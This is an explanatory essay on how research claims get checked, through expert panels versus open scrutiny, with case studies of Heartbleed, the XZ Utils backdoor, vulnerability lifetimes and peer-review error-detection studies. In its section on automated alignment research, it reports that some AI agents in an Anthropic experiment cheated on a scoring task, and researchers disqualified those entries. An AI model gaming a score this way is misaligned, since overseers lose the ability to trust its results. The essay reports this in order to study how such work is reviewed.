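# Expert panels and open scrutiny as ways of checking research claims

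## Two ways of checking a research claim

A research claim is a statement that someone has backed with evidence and wants others to rely on, for example that a drug lowers blood pressure, that a proof is complete, or that a computer program works correctly. Authors make mistakes that they have trouble seeing themselves, so most fields have some way for other people to check the work.

An expert panel is a small, named group trusted to check claims. The referees of a scientific journal form a panel, and so do the auditors of a company's accounts. Referees are often anonymous to the author, but the editor knows who they are and can follow up with them. Somebody picks the members for their competence and gives them a piece of work to examine, often with access to material that outsiders can't see, such as raw data or confidential files.

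In open scrutiny, the author publishes a claim with its evidence, and anyone who chooses to can review it. Nobody knows beforehand who the reviewers will be or how many there will be, and sometimes there are none.

Most arrangements combine expert panels with open scrutiny. A journal that sends a manuscript to three referees and then prints it uses a panel first and open scrutiny afterwards. The Alignment Journal, which publishes research on understanding and steering AI systems, mixes the two more thoroughly. It pays its reviewers, with a bonus for early reviews, but it also lists papers under review on its public website, so outsiders can look at a submission while the panel is still assessing it. It publishes a summary of the reviews with every paper.

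### Linus's law

The best-known argument for open scrutiny comes from software. Linus Torvalds developed the Linux kernel, the core of an operating system, in public from about 1991. He released new versions constantly, sometimes more than one a day early on, and any user could read the source code. Eric Raymond tried to explain why this had not ended in chaos in his late-1990s essay *The Cathedral and the Bazaar*. Builders of software "cathedrals" think of bugs as deep and devious, so a dedicated few spend months hunting them before each release. Developers in the Linux "bazaar" assume that most bugs become easy to fix soon after a release reaches a crowd of keen users. Raymond summarized the idea as "given enough eyeballs, all bugs are shallow" and named it Linus's law.

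People quote that version, which Raymond meant as the informal one. His fuller wording, in the chapter *Release Early, Release Often*, is that with enough beta-testers (users who try out early versions) and fellow developers, "almost every problem will be characterized quickly and the fix obvious to someone".

The difference between the two wordings matters for research. "Eyeballs" suggests people reading through code in search of flaws, while the longer form describes people who run a program, hit a problem and report it. Jeff Jones made this point on Microsoft's security blog in 2006, where he wrote that Raymond's original lesson does not mention visual inspection. He added that permission to inspect code does not prove that anyone inspects it. Microsoft sold closed software and had an interest in the conclusion, but Jones describes Raymond's text correctly. He also asked readers to imagine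 two projects with 500 active users each, an open one with 5 core developers and about 20 users who contribute code, and a closed one with 50 developers and 50 testers. It would be odd to expect the open project to fix more bugs merely because it is open, since the number of fixes depends on how many people actually work on them.

Raymond's account of why the bazaar works supports this reading, because it starts from a symptom that somebody has already met. A complicated bug can cause several symptoms, and some trails from symptom to cause are much harder to follow than others. Nobody can tell in advance which trails are easy. A single skilled developer who tries them one at a time may well start with a bad one, but if many people each start from the symptom on their own machine, somebody is likely to find an easy trail right away. Raymond thought skill and knowledge of the code matter more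 for simple bugs that anyone can reproduce. For subtle bugs, he expected many people working in parallel to beat a few, even if the few were much better programmers on average.

Raymond likened group debugging to the finding that a group's average opinion is more reliable than that of a randomly chosen member. The comparison is loose because debugging depends on one person being right and the others recognising it, not on averaging opinions.

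He also explained why communication does not overwhelm the crowd. If everybody on a project of N people talks to everybody else, there are N(N − 1)/2 lines of communication, or 44,850 for 300 people. But the outer ring of testers and contributors hardly talk to one another. They send their reports to a core of typically one to three people, and a core of three has only three lines within it. So the bazaar has a small panel at its centre. The crowd finds and diagnoses problems, and a few trusted people decide what goes into the program.

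Raymond's evidence for the law was the Linux kernel and his own mail program, fetchmail, whose list of testers reached nearly 300. He argued that if the law were false, a system as complex as Linux should at some point have collapsed under its undiscovered bugs. This is a weak test, because a kernel can run for years with serious errors that don't stop it running. Many vulnerabilities (software errors that an attacker could exploit) are of this kind, and ordinary users never encounter them, so they have nothing to report. The standard example is Heartbleed, a flaw that remained for two years in a widely used open-source encryption library. Somebody has to look for such flaws without a symptom to start from, and Raymond's longer wording gives no assurance that anybody will.

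### The steps of a review

Torvalds himself objected to part of Raymond's first draft, which had it that every problem would be transparent to somebody. The person who understands and fixes a problem, he said, is often not the person who found it, and "finding it is the bigger challenge". For research claims it helps to divide the work further. A review has to complete five steps:

1. Access: a reviewer can get hold of the claim and of the evidence that would expose an error in it.
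2. Attention: the reviewer examines the relevant part with some care.
3. Detection: the reviewer notices the error.
4. Triage: whoever receives the report sorts it, as real or false, serious or trivial.
5. Correction: someone with the power to do so repairs the work, and the people who relied on it hear about the repair.

In an invented example, a team tries a fertiliser on 100 plots and finds an average gain of 0.5 kilograms per plot, with a standard deviation (a measure of spread) of 5 kilograms. To judge whether the average gain might be luck, the team needs its standard error, which is the standard deviation divided by the square root of the number of plots, or 5/√100 = 0.5. But the formula in the paper omits the square root, so the team divides 5 by 100, gets 0.05, and reports a gain ten times its standard error. The gain actually equals its standard error, and chance could easily have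 produced it.

The error can survive at any of the five steps, and in each case the fertiliser still seems to work. The paper may give only the final result, without the formula or the measurements, so that even an expert statistician could not find the mistake. The formula may be in an online appendix, but the four hundred people who download the paper read only the summary. A referee may open the appendix but find the formula so familiar that she doesn't notice that the square root is missing. A student may spot the mistake and write to the journal, where the editor has forty other complaints that week, most of them confused, and files this one with the rest. Or the editor may post a correction, but only after a government handbook has copied the original figure, and nobody at the ministry reads the journal.

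For one reviewer, the chance that the error gets corrected is a product:

P(corrected) = P(access) × P(attention) × P(detection) × P(triage) × P(correction)

Each factor is the chance that a step succeeds if all the earlier ones have. If every factor is 0.8, the product is about 0.33, so the error survives about two times out of three. Replacing the reviewer with one who never misses an error she examines raises the product only to about 0.41. If any factor is zero, improving the others does nothing. Extra reviewers give attention and detection more chances to succeed, but they do not help if all of them lack the same data or if all their reports go to the same overworked editor.

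Panels and open scrutiny tend to be strong at different points along this chain. Appointing a panel largely secures access and attention, since the members get the files and have agreed to read them. Publication gives everyone access at once but relies on interested readers to examine the work. Triage is easier with a panel, because the reports are few and come from people whose competence the editor already trusts. Open scrutiny brings in reports from anybody, but access to the evidence can make those reports more useful. Raymond noticed that users who cannot see the source code report only surface symptoms and leave out the background a developer needs, while users who can see it may point to the exact line at fault. Similarly, a reader of the fertiliser paper who can write "the square root is missing from the formula in the appendix" leaves the editor little work to do. A panel that reports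 before publication can often withhold its approval until the author corrects the work, whereas an outside reader who writes in afterwards can usually only ask for a correction.

### Safety research done by AI systems

The choice between a panel and open scrutiny has become pressing in research on making AI systems safe. Much of this field is called alignment research, which tries to get AI systems to pursue the aims their developers intend and to find out whether they do. In automated safety research, AI agents do much of the work of reading the literature, proposing methods, running experiments and writing up the results. The purpose of automating this work is to make it faster. Joe Carlsmith, in *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025), worries that AI labour will hugely accelerate the building of more capable systems while safety work still depends on human researchers, who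 are slow and scarce.

Companies already do some of this. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) describes an experiment in which the company gave nine copies of its model Claude Opus 4.6 a workspace each, a shared forum, and a server that scored their ideas. The agents had to find ways to train a strong model with a weaker one as its teacher, a stand-in for people supervising systems cleverer than themselves. A score of 0 meant that the strong model did no better than its teacher, and 1 that it did as well as it possibly could. Two human researchers had reached 0.23 after spending seven days on the most promising known methods. The agents reached 0.97 after five more days, at a cost of about $18,000. Some agents cheated, including one that noticed that the most common answer to a maths problem was usually right and told the strong model to pick that answer and ignore the teacher.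 Anthropic's researchers caught such entries and disqualified them. When they tried the agents' best method on a production model, it brought no statistically significant improvement. The score of 0.97 was real, but people had to examine the methods and run a further test elsewhere to learn how useful the result was.

By August 2026 Anthropic had agents working on ten kinds of misbehaviour in AI models, including deception and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), and reported improvements on all ten. These are still the easier cases to check, because a benchmark can score each attempt. In *Three types of automated alignment work*, Cotton-Barratt (2026) separates such empirical research from conceptual research on what "aligned" should mean and how to measure it, and from the direct work of making a particular system more aligned. Carlsmith expects people to be reasonably good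 at evaluating the empirical research, much as they are in physics or biology. Reviewers of conceptual work can mostly only think hard about the argument, and he thinks humanity has a much weaker record at that.

Alignment is also a young field, as Carlsmith points out, with few experts who can give feedback. This is a problem for both kinds of review. A panel has to draw on a small pool of people, many of whom probably share teachers and assumptions, while a large public may include hardly anyone able to judge the work.

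Much of the evidence is also confidential. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, had extensive inside access when it studied how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), it could share its highest-level conclusions freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could help other AI developers move faster. METR could disclose that there were redactions and describe which important evidence it had to leave out. Outside readers still cannot get past the first step in reviewing those conclusions, which is access to the evidence. METR also had a private version of the company's August report for its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). It agreed that the catastrophic risks from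 the models in question were low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Anthropic did publish the code and data from the experiment with nine agents, so anyone can examine them.

The most serious difficulty is that an error might come to light too late. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) describes a programme in which each generation of AI agents helps to study the next. The programme produces an overall safety assessment, a judgement from all the evidence of how likely the new system is to be dangerously misaligned. If the assessment is favourable enough, the developer deploys the system, which then helps to assess its successor. In most sciences a mistaken result causes trouble in later experiments and somebody eventually traces it. Here the developer could rely on an overoptimistic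 assessment and deploy a misaligned system before anyone has caught the mistake. Bowkis and colleagues also argue that research by AI agents will tend to contain precisely the errors that human reviewers miss. Raymond's testers could run into bugs without serious harm, because a crash lost them only an afternoon and cautious users could stay on the last version marked stable. With a dangerously misaligned AI system, running into the problem in use may itself be the accident that the research was supposed to prevent.

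## Who looks when anyone may look

Publication lets anyone examine a claim, and open-source software is a good place to study how often people do. Anyone may read the code, and each project keeps a dated record of changes, so a researcher can often tell who wrote a faulty line, who approved it and how many years passed before someone fixed it.

### Heartbleed

OpenSSL is a free software library that many web servers use for TLS, the protocol that encrypts web traffic such as passwords and card numbers. A TLS extension called heartbeat lets one of two connected computers check that the other is still responding. The first computer sends a short message, and the other returns a copy. The message consists of a one-byte type, a two-byte content length, the content, and at least 16 bytes of padding.

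OpenSSL's code read the stated length but never compared it with the size of the message that had arrived. An attacker could therefore send a single byte of content and give its length as 65,535, the largest number that fits into two bytes. The server would send back that byte along with whatever was in the next 65,534 bytes of its memory. OpenSSL's security advisory (2014) put the leak at up to 64 kilobytes, but an attacker could repeat the request as often as they liked. Engineers at Codenomicon, a Finnish security company, tried the attack on their own servers. They reported on their page *The Heartbleed Bug* that they had obtained secret encryption keys, passwords, emails and business documents, and that the attack had left no trace in the logs.

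The repair needed one comparison, which the security researcher Dan Kaminsky printed on his blog. If 1 + 2 + the stated length + 16 is greater than the length of the record received, the server should drop the message. In the attack above, the sum is 65,554 bytes and the message is 20 bytes long. Kaminsky (2014) found it alarming that finding such a flaw took years and required one of the cleverest people in the field, even though the length field was plainly visible in the change.

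Robin Seggelmann, a graduate student in Münster, wrote the code and was well qualified to do so, having co-authored the heartbeat specification. Stephen Henson of the OpenSSL team reviewed the change and added it to the library. *Support for TLS/DTLS heartbeats* (Henson, 2011), his entry in the project's records, names both men. Deutsche Telekom, Seggelmann's later employer, published his account of the mistake without his name in *heartbleed developer talks about the error in openssl programm*. He had failed to check that a length variable held a realistic value, and the only reviewer missed the error too, before the public had any chance to look at the code.

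The flaw then survived for more than two years:

- 31 December 2011: Henson adds the heartbeat code to the development version.
- 14 March 2012: OpenSSL releases it to users in version 1.0.1.
- About 21 March 2014: Neel Mehta of Google finds the flaw.
- 1 April 2014: Mehta reports it to OpenSSL.
- 3 April 2014: Codenomicon's engineers find it independently.
- 5 April 2014: Henson commits the repair.
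- 7 April 2014: OpenSSL publishes the repaired version and its advisory.

By then the faulty version ran on somewhere between a quarter and just over half of the encrypted sites among the million most visited. Bruce Schneier (2014) pointed out in *The Human Side of Heartbleed* that thousands of large companies used OpenSSL for free, and none took the time to review the code after its release.

The project itself had little time to spare. The Register (2014) described a core team of four volunteers who relied on donations and sponsorship. Donations came to about $2,000 a year, according to *Of Money, Responsibility, and Pride* (2014) by Steve Marquess, who handled the money. Henson was the only team member without a regular job elsewhere. An article in Communications of the ACM estimated that $2,000 buys about 20 hours of a good programmer's time, which is about a seventh of a second for each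 of the more than half a million lines of code. The comparison exaggerates the neglect, because most of the money Marquess raised for OpenSSL came from contracts and only a small part from donations. But nearly all the clients paid for specific work, and hardly anyone paid for reviewing old code. Marquess had about $100,000 in signed contracts that nobody was free to work on, and he thought the project needed at least six full-time developers.

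Marquess also asked why so many outsiders had missed the bug. Security researchers had studied OpenSSL for years and published papers on what they found, and any of them could have built a reputation by finding this bug. He added that a company or government agency might have spotted it and kept quiet. People who want to exploit an open library can read its code too, and they have no reason to report what they find. Since the attack left no trace in the logs, nobody could tell afterwards whether anyone had used it.

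Mehta later told the Sydney Morning Herald that he had been auditing OpenSSL line by line. The Codenomicon engineers found the flaw while improving a security testing tool. In both cases an employer was paying skilled people to look for flaws. Neither find began with a user whose program had crashed, which was the situation Raymond had in mind.

### How long flaws last in open code

Two years is a short time for a serious flaw to sit in public view by the standards of open-source software. In *How Long Do Vulnerabilities Live in the Code?*, Alexopoulos, Brack and colleagues (2022) collected 5,914 vulnerabilities from 11 open-source projects and estimated the lifetimes of 5,436 of them. They measured a vulnerability's lifetime from the change that introduced it to the change that repaired it.

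The date a vulnerability was repaired is usually known, but the date it was introduced is hard to determine. To estimate it, the researchers looked at the lines each repair touched, found the earlier changes that had last altered those lines or their neighbours, and took a weighted average of the dates of those changes. They tested the method on 1,171 vulnerabilities whose origins other people had traced by hand. The estimate for a single vulnerability can easily be wrong by two or three years. The errors largely cancel in a big sample, where the estimated average time from introduction to repair was 117 days too long.

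The average lifetime was about four years, with large differences between projects:

| Project | Vulnerabilities collected | Average lifetime (years) | Median lifetime (years) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chromium (web browser) | 1,580 | 2.1 | 1.6 |
| Firefox (web browser) | 1,498 | 3.7 | 3.0 |
| Linux kernel | 1,473 | 4.7 | 3.7 |
| OpenSSL | 144 | 7.1 | 6.9 |
| Tcpdump (network analysis tool) | 115 | 8.7 | 8.9 |
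| All 11 projects | 5,914 | 4.1 | 3.0 |

Over the whole collection the lifetimes roughly follow an exponential distribution, the same curve that describes radioactive decay. If the mean lifetime is m years, the share of vulnerabilities that last longer than t years is

P(T > t) = e^(−t/m)

Heartbleed became notorious for the damage it could do, but people found it comparatively early. It lasted 2.3 years from Henson's commit to his repair. The median lifetime of the OpenSSL vulnerabilities in the collection was 6.9 years, so half of them were at least three times as old as Heartbleed when somebody repaired them. If lifetimes followed an exponential distribution with OpenSSL's mean of about 7 years, e^(−2.3/7), or about 72%, would outlast Heartbleed. That estimate is rough because the distribution fits OpenSSL's lifetimes badly, giving a median of 4.9 years instead of 6.9.

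Under an exponential distribution, a flaw that has survived for ten years is just as likely to be removed in the coming year as one introduced last week. That chance is 22% a year for a mean lifetime of 4 years, and 13% for a mean of 7 years. If the crowd caught most flaws soon after release and left a few hard ones behind, the chance would start high and then drop. Alexopoulos and colleagues also found that, within a project, the type of flaw made no significant difference to its lifetime, and they suggest that people discover vulnerabilities in an order that is close to random.

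The steady rate is an average over thousands of flaws, and attention to any one piece of code can come in bursts. At 13% a year, the chance of a discovery in a 13-day period is about half a percent. Yet Codenomicon found Heartbleed 13 days after Mehta did, although nobody had reported it in the previous two years. Jussi Eronen (2014), of the Finnish agency that handled Codenomicon's report, confirmed that the company found it independently. A likely explanation is that Apple and the makers of GnuTLS, another encryption library, had repaired embarrassing flaws in their TLS code in February and March 2014, and several people started to wonder what else was wrong with such code.

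These lifetimes cover only vulnerabilities that somebody has found. Many of the flaws still in the code will turn out to be old, so the true average is probably longer than the measured one. There is also a bias in the other direction, because the collection includes only flaws with an entry in the main public catalogue of vulnerabilities, and developers often repair a bug before the next release without requesting an entry. Automated testing has exposed more than 3,000 bugs in the Linux kernel that developers then repaired, and most of them never got an entry. The open process may therefore take much less than four years for flaws that tools catch at once.

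Fuzzing, which feeds a program huge numbers of odd inputs until something breaks, became common in open-source projects around 2016. It is especially good at finding errors in the handling of memory, but the recorded lifetimes of such errors in Linux did not fall relative to those of other errors. Testers kept finding very old flaws in parts of the kernel that earlier testers had already fuzzed, and AI systems now find old flaws too. The shortage in Linux may now be of attention from maintainers rather than from people looking for bugs. Bai, She and colleagues (2026) conclude in *SoK*, a review of how kernel bugs get repaired, that automated tools report bugs faster than the overworked maintainers can deal with them.

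### What Heartbleed proves

Heartbleed shows that "anyone can check this" does not imply "somebody has checked this". In *Probabilistic genotyping code review and testing*, a paper on software that interprets DNA evidence for the courts, Buckleton, Bright and colleagues (2022) report hearing people make this inference about open-source programs in their field. They tried one such program, Lab Retriever, on the simplest case they could think of, a clean DNA sample from one person, and found two errors that nobody had reported.

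They also retell the story of Kerberos, an open-source system for secure logins. In 1988 people noticed that version 4 generated keys from numbers so predictable that an attacker could guess a key within seconds. In 1989 a developer added a better routine to the source code, but the program never used it. Everyone assumed the problem was solved, and nobody checked the public code until the flaw came up again in 1995. Openness may have done some harm here, because each user could assume that others had checked the code.

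Buckleton and colleagues go further and argue that reading code is a poor way to find errors. After their own program, STRmix, was released, 14 faults were found in it, none of them by reading the code. Eleven were found when someone repeated parts of the calculation separately, and three when a user or developer noticed an odd result. But the company lets outsiders read the code only under supervision and a confidentiality agreement, so few people have had the chance to find faults that way. The company also has an interest in Buckleton's conclusion. Mehta's audit shows that a skilled reader can find a serious flaw that years of use had not exposed.

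Heartbleed does not show that closed review works better. To show that, we would need to know how long similar flaws last in closed programs, and all 11 projects in the lifetime study are open. Closed programs can have long-lived flaws too. In November 2014, seven months after Heartbleed, Microsoft repaired a flaw in Windows that IBM researchers traced back to Windows 95, although Microsoft had far more money than OpenSSL and employed people to review its code. Neither case can be used to estimate how often flaws go unnoticed for so long.

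Raymond's defence, in an interview with the New York Times, was that in Heartbleed's case "there weren't any eyeballs". This is a fair reading of his law, under which bugs are shallow only if there are enough people, and the evidence about OpenSSL's staff supports him. But the same defence works for every bug. Whether there were enough eyeballs can always be inferred from how long the flaw lasted, so no bug could disprove the law. Raymond's fuller wording also doesn't specify when to start measuring how quickly a bug is dealt with. If the measurement starts when a user first reports a symptom, Heartbleed was repaired in less than a week and is a success for open source.

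To test the law, one has to count each project's reviewers before knowing what they found, then check whether flaws last for less time in projects with more reviewers. In the table, flaws last an average of 2 years in Chromium, where Google employs a large staff and pays outsiders for valid reports, and 7 years in OpenSSL, which has a handful of volunteers. This fits the law, but Alexopoulos and colleagues warn against comparing projects in this way because the lifetime of vulnerabilities closely follows the age of the code. A flaw can't outlast the line of code that contains it, so Chromium's shorter lifetimes could come from more reviewers, younger code or both.

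### Does old code get safer?

Another approach is to follow one body of code through time. If people keep finding and removing flaws, fewer should remain and reports should become rarer. Andy Ozment and Stuart Schechter tested this in 2006 on OpenBSD, an open-source operating system with a reputation for security. They counted the vulnerabilities reported over seven and a half years in code that already existed when their study period began in 1998. The rate of reports fell, but slowly. The median lifetime of these old vulnerabilities was at least 2.6 years, counted only from the start of the study period. Of all the vulnerabilities reported in OpenBSD during those years, 62% were already in the code at the start.

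In *Does OpenBSD and Firefox's Security Improve with Time?*, Shi, Zou and colleagues extended the work to 263 vulnerabilities over 22 years of OpenBSD and added 1,630 vulnerabilities over nine years of Firefox. They judged that both programs became more secure with age because developers removed old flaws, although today's developers do not necessarily write safer code than their predecessors.

Reports may fall, however, either because fewer flaws are left or because fewer people are looking for them. A team of about six to twelve OpenBSD developers has audited the code since 1996, but nobody has a record of how many hours outsiders spent on it each year. Alexopoulos and colleagues cite earlier research that found no clear decline in the discovery of vulnerabilities in several other programs, and that suggested any apparent decline might reflect reduced effort. Their own evidence on this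 question is mixed. Across their 11 projects, the average age of repaired vulnerabilities rose by about 43 days each year, which the researchers think more likely reflects a steady supply of new flaws in ageing code than a shrinking stock of old ones. But vulnerable lines were younger on average than the code as a whole, and in some projects the gap was growing. They take this as a sign that the oldest parts may be maturing.

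The comparison between OpenBSD and Firefox suggests that the number of reviewers is a poor measure of safety. A large group can find flaws quickly and still leave users less safe than a small team that introduces fewer of them. Vulnerabilities in Firefox had shorter lifetimes, and Shi and colleagues suggest that its larger developer community, test versions and public bug tracker may be the reason. But Firefox also had almost ten times as many known vulnerabilities for its size. This may be partly because a browser has to handle whatever any web page sends it, and partly because attackers and researchers both have good reasons to search it for flaws.

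### XZ Utils

The flaws in the cases so far were accidents, but in 2024 someone used a project's openness to insert one deliberately. The project was XZ Utils, a set of open-source tools for compressing files that most Linux systems include. Lasse Collin had maintained it more or less alone for years. In late 2021 a newcomer using the name Jia Tan began sending in useful improvements. During 2022 other accounts, with hardly any history elsewhere, complained on the project's mailing list about slow progress and pressed Collin to share the work. Collin replied that he had not lost interest but that long-term mental health problems limited what he could do, and he reminded them that the project was an unpaid hobby. Jia Tan gradually won his trust, gained the right to change the code directly, and by 2023 was publishing releases.

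Versions 5.6.0 and 5.6.1 of XZ Utils, from February and March 2024, contained a backdoor. On certain Linux systems it altered the program that handles remote logins, so that anyone with the attacker's secret key could run commands on the machine. Jia Tan had hidden the harmful code in files that humans can't read and that looked like damaged data for testing the compression. The script that activated it was in the packages that users download but not in the public repository where developers read the source, so someone could have read every line of text in the repository without finding it.

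Andres Freund, an engineer at Microsoft with no role in XZ Utils, was measuring the speed of a database on a test version of Debian, a widely used Linux system. He noticed that remote logins used a surprising amount of processor time and took about half a second longer than they should. He remembered odd error messages from a few weeks before and traced the delay to the compression library. He published his findings on 29 March 2024, five weeks after the first release containing the backdoor. The backdoor had reached test and development versions of several large Linux systems, but hardly any of the stable versions that most servers run.

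Freund's discovery is close to what Raymond described. A user noticed a symptom, had the skill and access to trace it into the code, and told everyone, and others explained the rest within days. It was also lucky, because Freund would have had nothing to trace if the attacker's code had run a little faster. Nobody knows whether other projects contain backdoors that cause no delay. The small core that decides what goes into an open program is more worrying. By 2024 the core of XZ Utils consisted of Collin and the attacker. The public had failed to relieve Collin for years, and the attacker, the one volunteer who did turn up to help, came because Collin was overloaded.

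### Comments on scientific papers

A mistake in a scientific paper rarely produces an obvious symptom, the way a software fault can slow a login. Readers have to check the argument or the data with no sign that anything is wrong, and most journals that have invited them to do so have received few responses.

In June 2006 the journal *Nature* began a four-month trial. Authors whose manuscripts went out to referees could also have them posted on a public website, where anyone could comment under their own name. *Nature* sent 1,369 papers to referees during the trial, and authors agreed to post 71 of them, about 5%. Of those, 33 received no comments. The other 38 received 92 technical comments, 49 of them on just eight papers. The website had plenty of visitors, so lack of publicity can't explain why so few people commented. The editors found most comments insubstantial, none reported that the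 comments had influenced a decision to publish, and *Nature* dropped the idea.

The trial gave scientists little reason to comment. Anyone who pointed out a serious error had to do so publicly, under their own name, and got no credit for it. The colleagues they criticized might later referee their papers or grant applications. Referees were already examining the same manuscript. The result shows how little volunteers contribute under those terms.

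*Atmospheric Chemistry and Physics* has done better with a permanent arrangement. Since 2001 it has posted manuscripts for public discussion alongside the referees' reports. Ulrich Pöschl, its founding editor, reported after about a decade that roughly one paper in four drew a comment from someone other than the referees and authors. That is a high rate for science, in a field whose members know one another's work, but roughly three papers in four still received no outside comment.

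Readers rarely comment on papers after publication. Simon Wakeling and colleagues studied comments on articles from PLOS, a large open-access publisher, between 2003 and 2016. Comment rates were low and had declined since 2010, and only about half of the comments discussed the research in the article. In 2013 the US National Institutes of Health opened PubMed Commons, which let scientists comment on any paper in PubMed, the main index of biomedical research. When the agency closed it in 2018, users had commented on about 6,000 of 28 million papers.

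These rates understate how many people look. Someone who reads a paper closely and finds nothing wrong usually writes nothing, and someone who finds an error may stop relying on the paper without reporting it, which leaves the error in the literature. When no one comments on a paper, other readers therefore can't tell whether anyone has read it carefully.

PubPeer, a website founded in 2012, removes one of the obstacles by letting people comment anonymously on any published paper. In a 2022 study, José Luis Ortega analysed about 40,000 posts there on some 25,000 publications. Those publications are a tiny share of the literature, since scientists publish well over two million papers a year. About two thirds of the comments concerned possible misconduct, especially manipulated images, and a few very active users wrote a large share of the comments. A person with a good eye can spot a duplicated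 image without the raw data or years of training in the field. Elisabeth Bik, a microbiologist, looked through the images in 20,621 biomedical papers from 40 journals, and she and two colleagues judged that 3.8% contained problematic figures. Some of those papers had been in print for almost twenty years.

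## What a single expert reviewer catches

A referee who agrees to review a paper gives it more attention than volunteers ever give most published work. The chance that a reviewer finds a given error in work she examines is called her detection rate. Researchers can't measure this rate on ordinary papers, because nobody has a complete list of the errors in them. They instead run planted-error studies, in which they insert known errors into a piece of work, send it to reviewers and count how many of those errors each reviewer reports.

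### Planted errors at the BMJ

The BMJ, a general medical journal, ran the best-known of these studies on about 600 of its reviewers. The researchers took three published reports of randomised trials, which assign treatments by chance, removed the authors' names, and inserted nine major and five minor errors of method into each report. The trials concerned medical records and communication, so reviewers from any branch of medicine could follow them. Each reviewer received the reports one at a time, several months apart.

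Schroter, Black and colleagues (2008) reported in *What errors do peer reviewers detect* that reviewers found an average of 2.58 of the nine major errors in the first paper, 2.71 in the second and 3.0 in the third, or about 30%. If each of the other four steps of a review succeeds 80% of the time, a single reviewer with this detection rate gets a given error corrected about one time in eight. Houghton (2022) says in *Keep calm and carry on*, a commentary on the failings of established journals, that the reviewers found only about one in five of the minor errors. The reviewers also differed a lot, with a standard deviation of almost two major errors.

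In all three papers, the reviewers most often caught biased randomisation, a flaw in how the trial assigned people to its groups. More than 60% of those who recommended rejection reported it, but fewer than 40% of the rest did. The errors that reviewers tended to miss included those about the context of the study.

The BMJ also tested whether training helps. After the first paper, one group of reviewers attended a full-day workshop, another received a package to study at home, and a control group got nothing. Most of the trained reviewers expected their reviews to improve. On the second paper, the home-study group found an average of 3.14 major errors and the workshop group 2.96, compared with 2.13 in the control group (Schroter, Black and colleagues, 2004, *Effects of training on quality of peer review*). On the third paper, about six months later, the remaining difference was not statistically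 significant. Even at their best, the trained reviewers missed about two thirds of the major errors.

Cochrane's *What are the benefits of training peer reviewers?* covers ten other trials of training and concludes that it may bring little or no improvement, though with low confidence in most of the evidence. The choice of reviewer may matter more. In *Impact of interventions to improve the quality of peer review*, Bruce, Chauvin and colleagues (2016) pooled two trials and found that final manuscripts improved when a journal added a statistician to the usual referees. But editors can't easily pick good reviewers from their CVs. In *The Relationship of Previous Training and Experience of Journal Peer Reviewers*, Callaham and Tercier (2007) compared the backgrounds of 306 reviewers with editors' ratings of their work. Academic rank and formal training in statistics or critical appraisal did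 not predict better reviews.

### Why the BMJ figure could be too low or too high

A reviewer may see more errors than she reports. Trisha Greenhalgh unknowingly took part in another BMJ test, in which the journal planted eight errors in a paper and none of 300 reviewers reported more than five. In a letter to Times Higher Education, she recalled telling the editors that the paper was beyond repair, listing three fatal flaws and offering to look for more. Her review gave the editors enough to decide whether to print the paper, but it would count as finding three errors and missing five.

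Schroter and colleagues accept that some of their reviewers may have stopped once they had found enough errors to reject a paper, but this can't explain the whole result. Reviewers who did not recommend rejection had no such reason to stop, and they found fewer errors than those who recommended it. In the control group, about a quarter of reviewers did not recommend rejecting the second paper, despite its nine major errors. Richard Smith, who edited the BMJ at the time, also pointed out in Times Higher Education that some of the errors in the journal's tests were errors of interpretation, not technical slips.

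The conditions of the trial could have biased the results in either direction. Reviewers were unpaid and knew that the papers were part of a study, so they may have made less effort than usual, or more because they were being watched. A few searched for the papers, found the published originals, and either assumed the work was sound or realised that someone had tampered with it and looked harder. The results also come only from reviewers who were willing to take part, fewer than half of those the BMJ considered. Those who dropped out after the first paper had found fewer errors in it than those who stayed.

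Planted errors may also be easier or harder to find than natural ones. An author has usually read her own paper many times, so the mistakes that remain are ones she has missed, and referees who learned the same methods may miss them too. Planted errors have not gone through this checking, which suggests that the BMJ figure is too high for natural errors. But a specialist reading about her own subject may notice an implausible result that a general reviewer would accept.

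In one study, 260 readers looked for contradictions that were already in the published report of a clinical trial, such as numbers in a table and a figure that could not both be true. Together they found 39, but on average each reader missed 95% of them, a result cited in the NHS's *Effect of revealing authors conflicts of interests in peer review*. The readers ranged from medical students to professors, so this is not a detection rate for experts. Listing all 39 would also be tedious. Still, the study gives no reason to think that people find natural errors more easily than planted ones.

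The number of errors a reviewer finds can depend on a paper's conclusion, even when the methods are the same. *Positive-outcome bias in peer review* (2010), a summary by the science editors' association EASE, describes an experiment with two orthopaedic journals. Each of 210 reviewers received one of two versions of a trial report that differed only in whether the treatment had worked. Reviewers found fewer errors in the positive version, gave its methods higher marks and were more likely to recommend it. Panel members who want a result to be true may likewise examine the evidence for it less thoroughly.

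### Security flaws in code

Code reviewers get results similar to those of medical reviewers, although their task is more definite. A security flaw either lets an attacker in or it doesn't, whereas medical reviewers cannot rerun a trial to see whether a suspected error matters. In 2013 Anne Edmundson and colleagues hired 30 developers to review a small web application by hand. It had seven known vulnerabilities of three common types, and none of the developers found all seven. More experienced developers were not necessarily more accurate.

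In Edmundson's study, developers who reported more real vulnerabilities also tended to report more false ones. One likely reason is that reviewers set different thresholds for what to report. A developer who reports everything that looks suspicious will catch more flaws than an equally skilled colleague who reports only what she is sure of, but someone then has to sort through the extra false alarms. The number of real flaws a reviewer finds is therefore an incomplete measure of skill.

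In *Why Don't Developers Detect Improper Input Validation?*, Braz, Fregnan and colleagues (2021) studied what makes a flaw easy to recognise. They asked 146 volunteers, most of them working developers, to review about 140 lines of code from a system for managing employees' holidays. The code accepted user input without checking it, and the researchers randomly gave each volunteer one of two versions.

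In one version, the program pasted the user's input straight into a database query, so an attacker could change the query by typing in a piece of query language. This attack, called SQL injection, appears in textbooks and even in a well-known web comic. In the other version, the program accepted a quantity without checking its range, so a user could gain an unfair benefit by entering a negative number. Both flaws are equally easy to fix, but the unchecked quantity is not linked to a famous attack.

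Of the 80 people who reviewed code with the SQL injection, 52 found it (65%). Only 14 of the 66 who reviewed code with the unchecked quantity found it (21%). Braz and colleagues describe developers as seven times more likely to detect the SQL injection, but that figure is an odds ratio. The detection rate was about three times as high.

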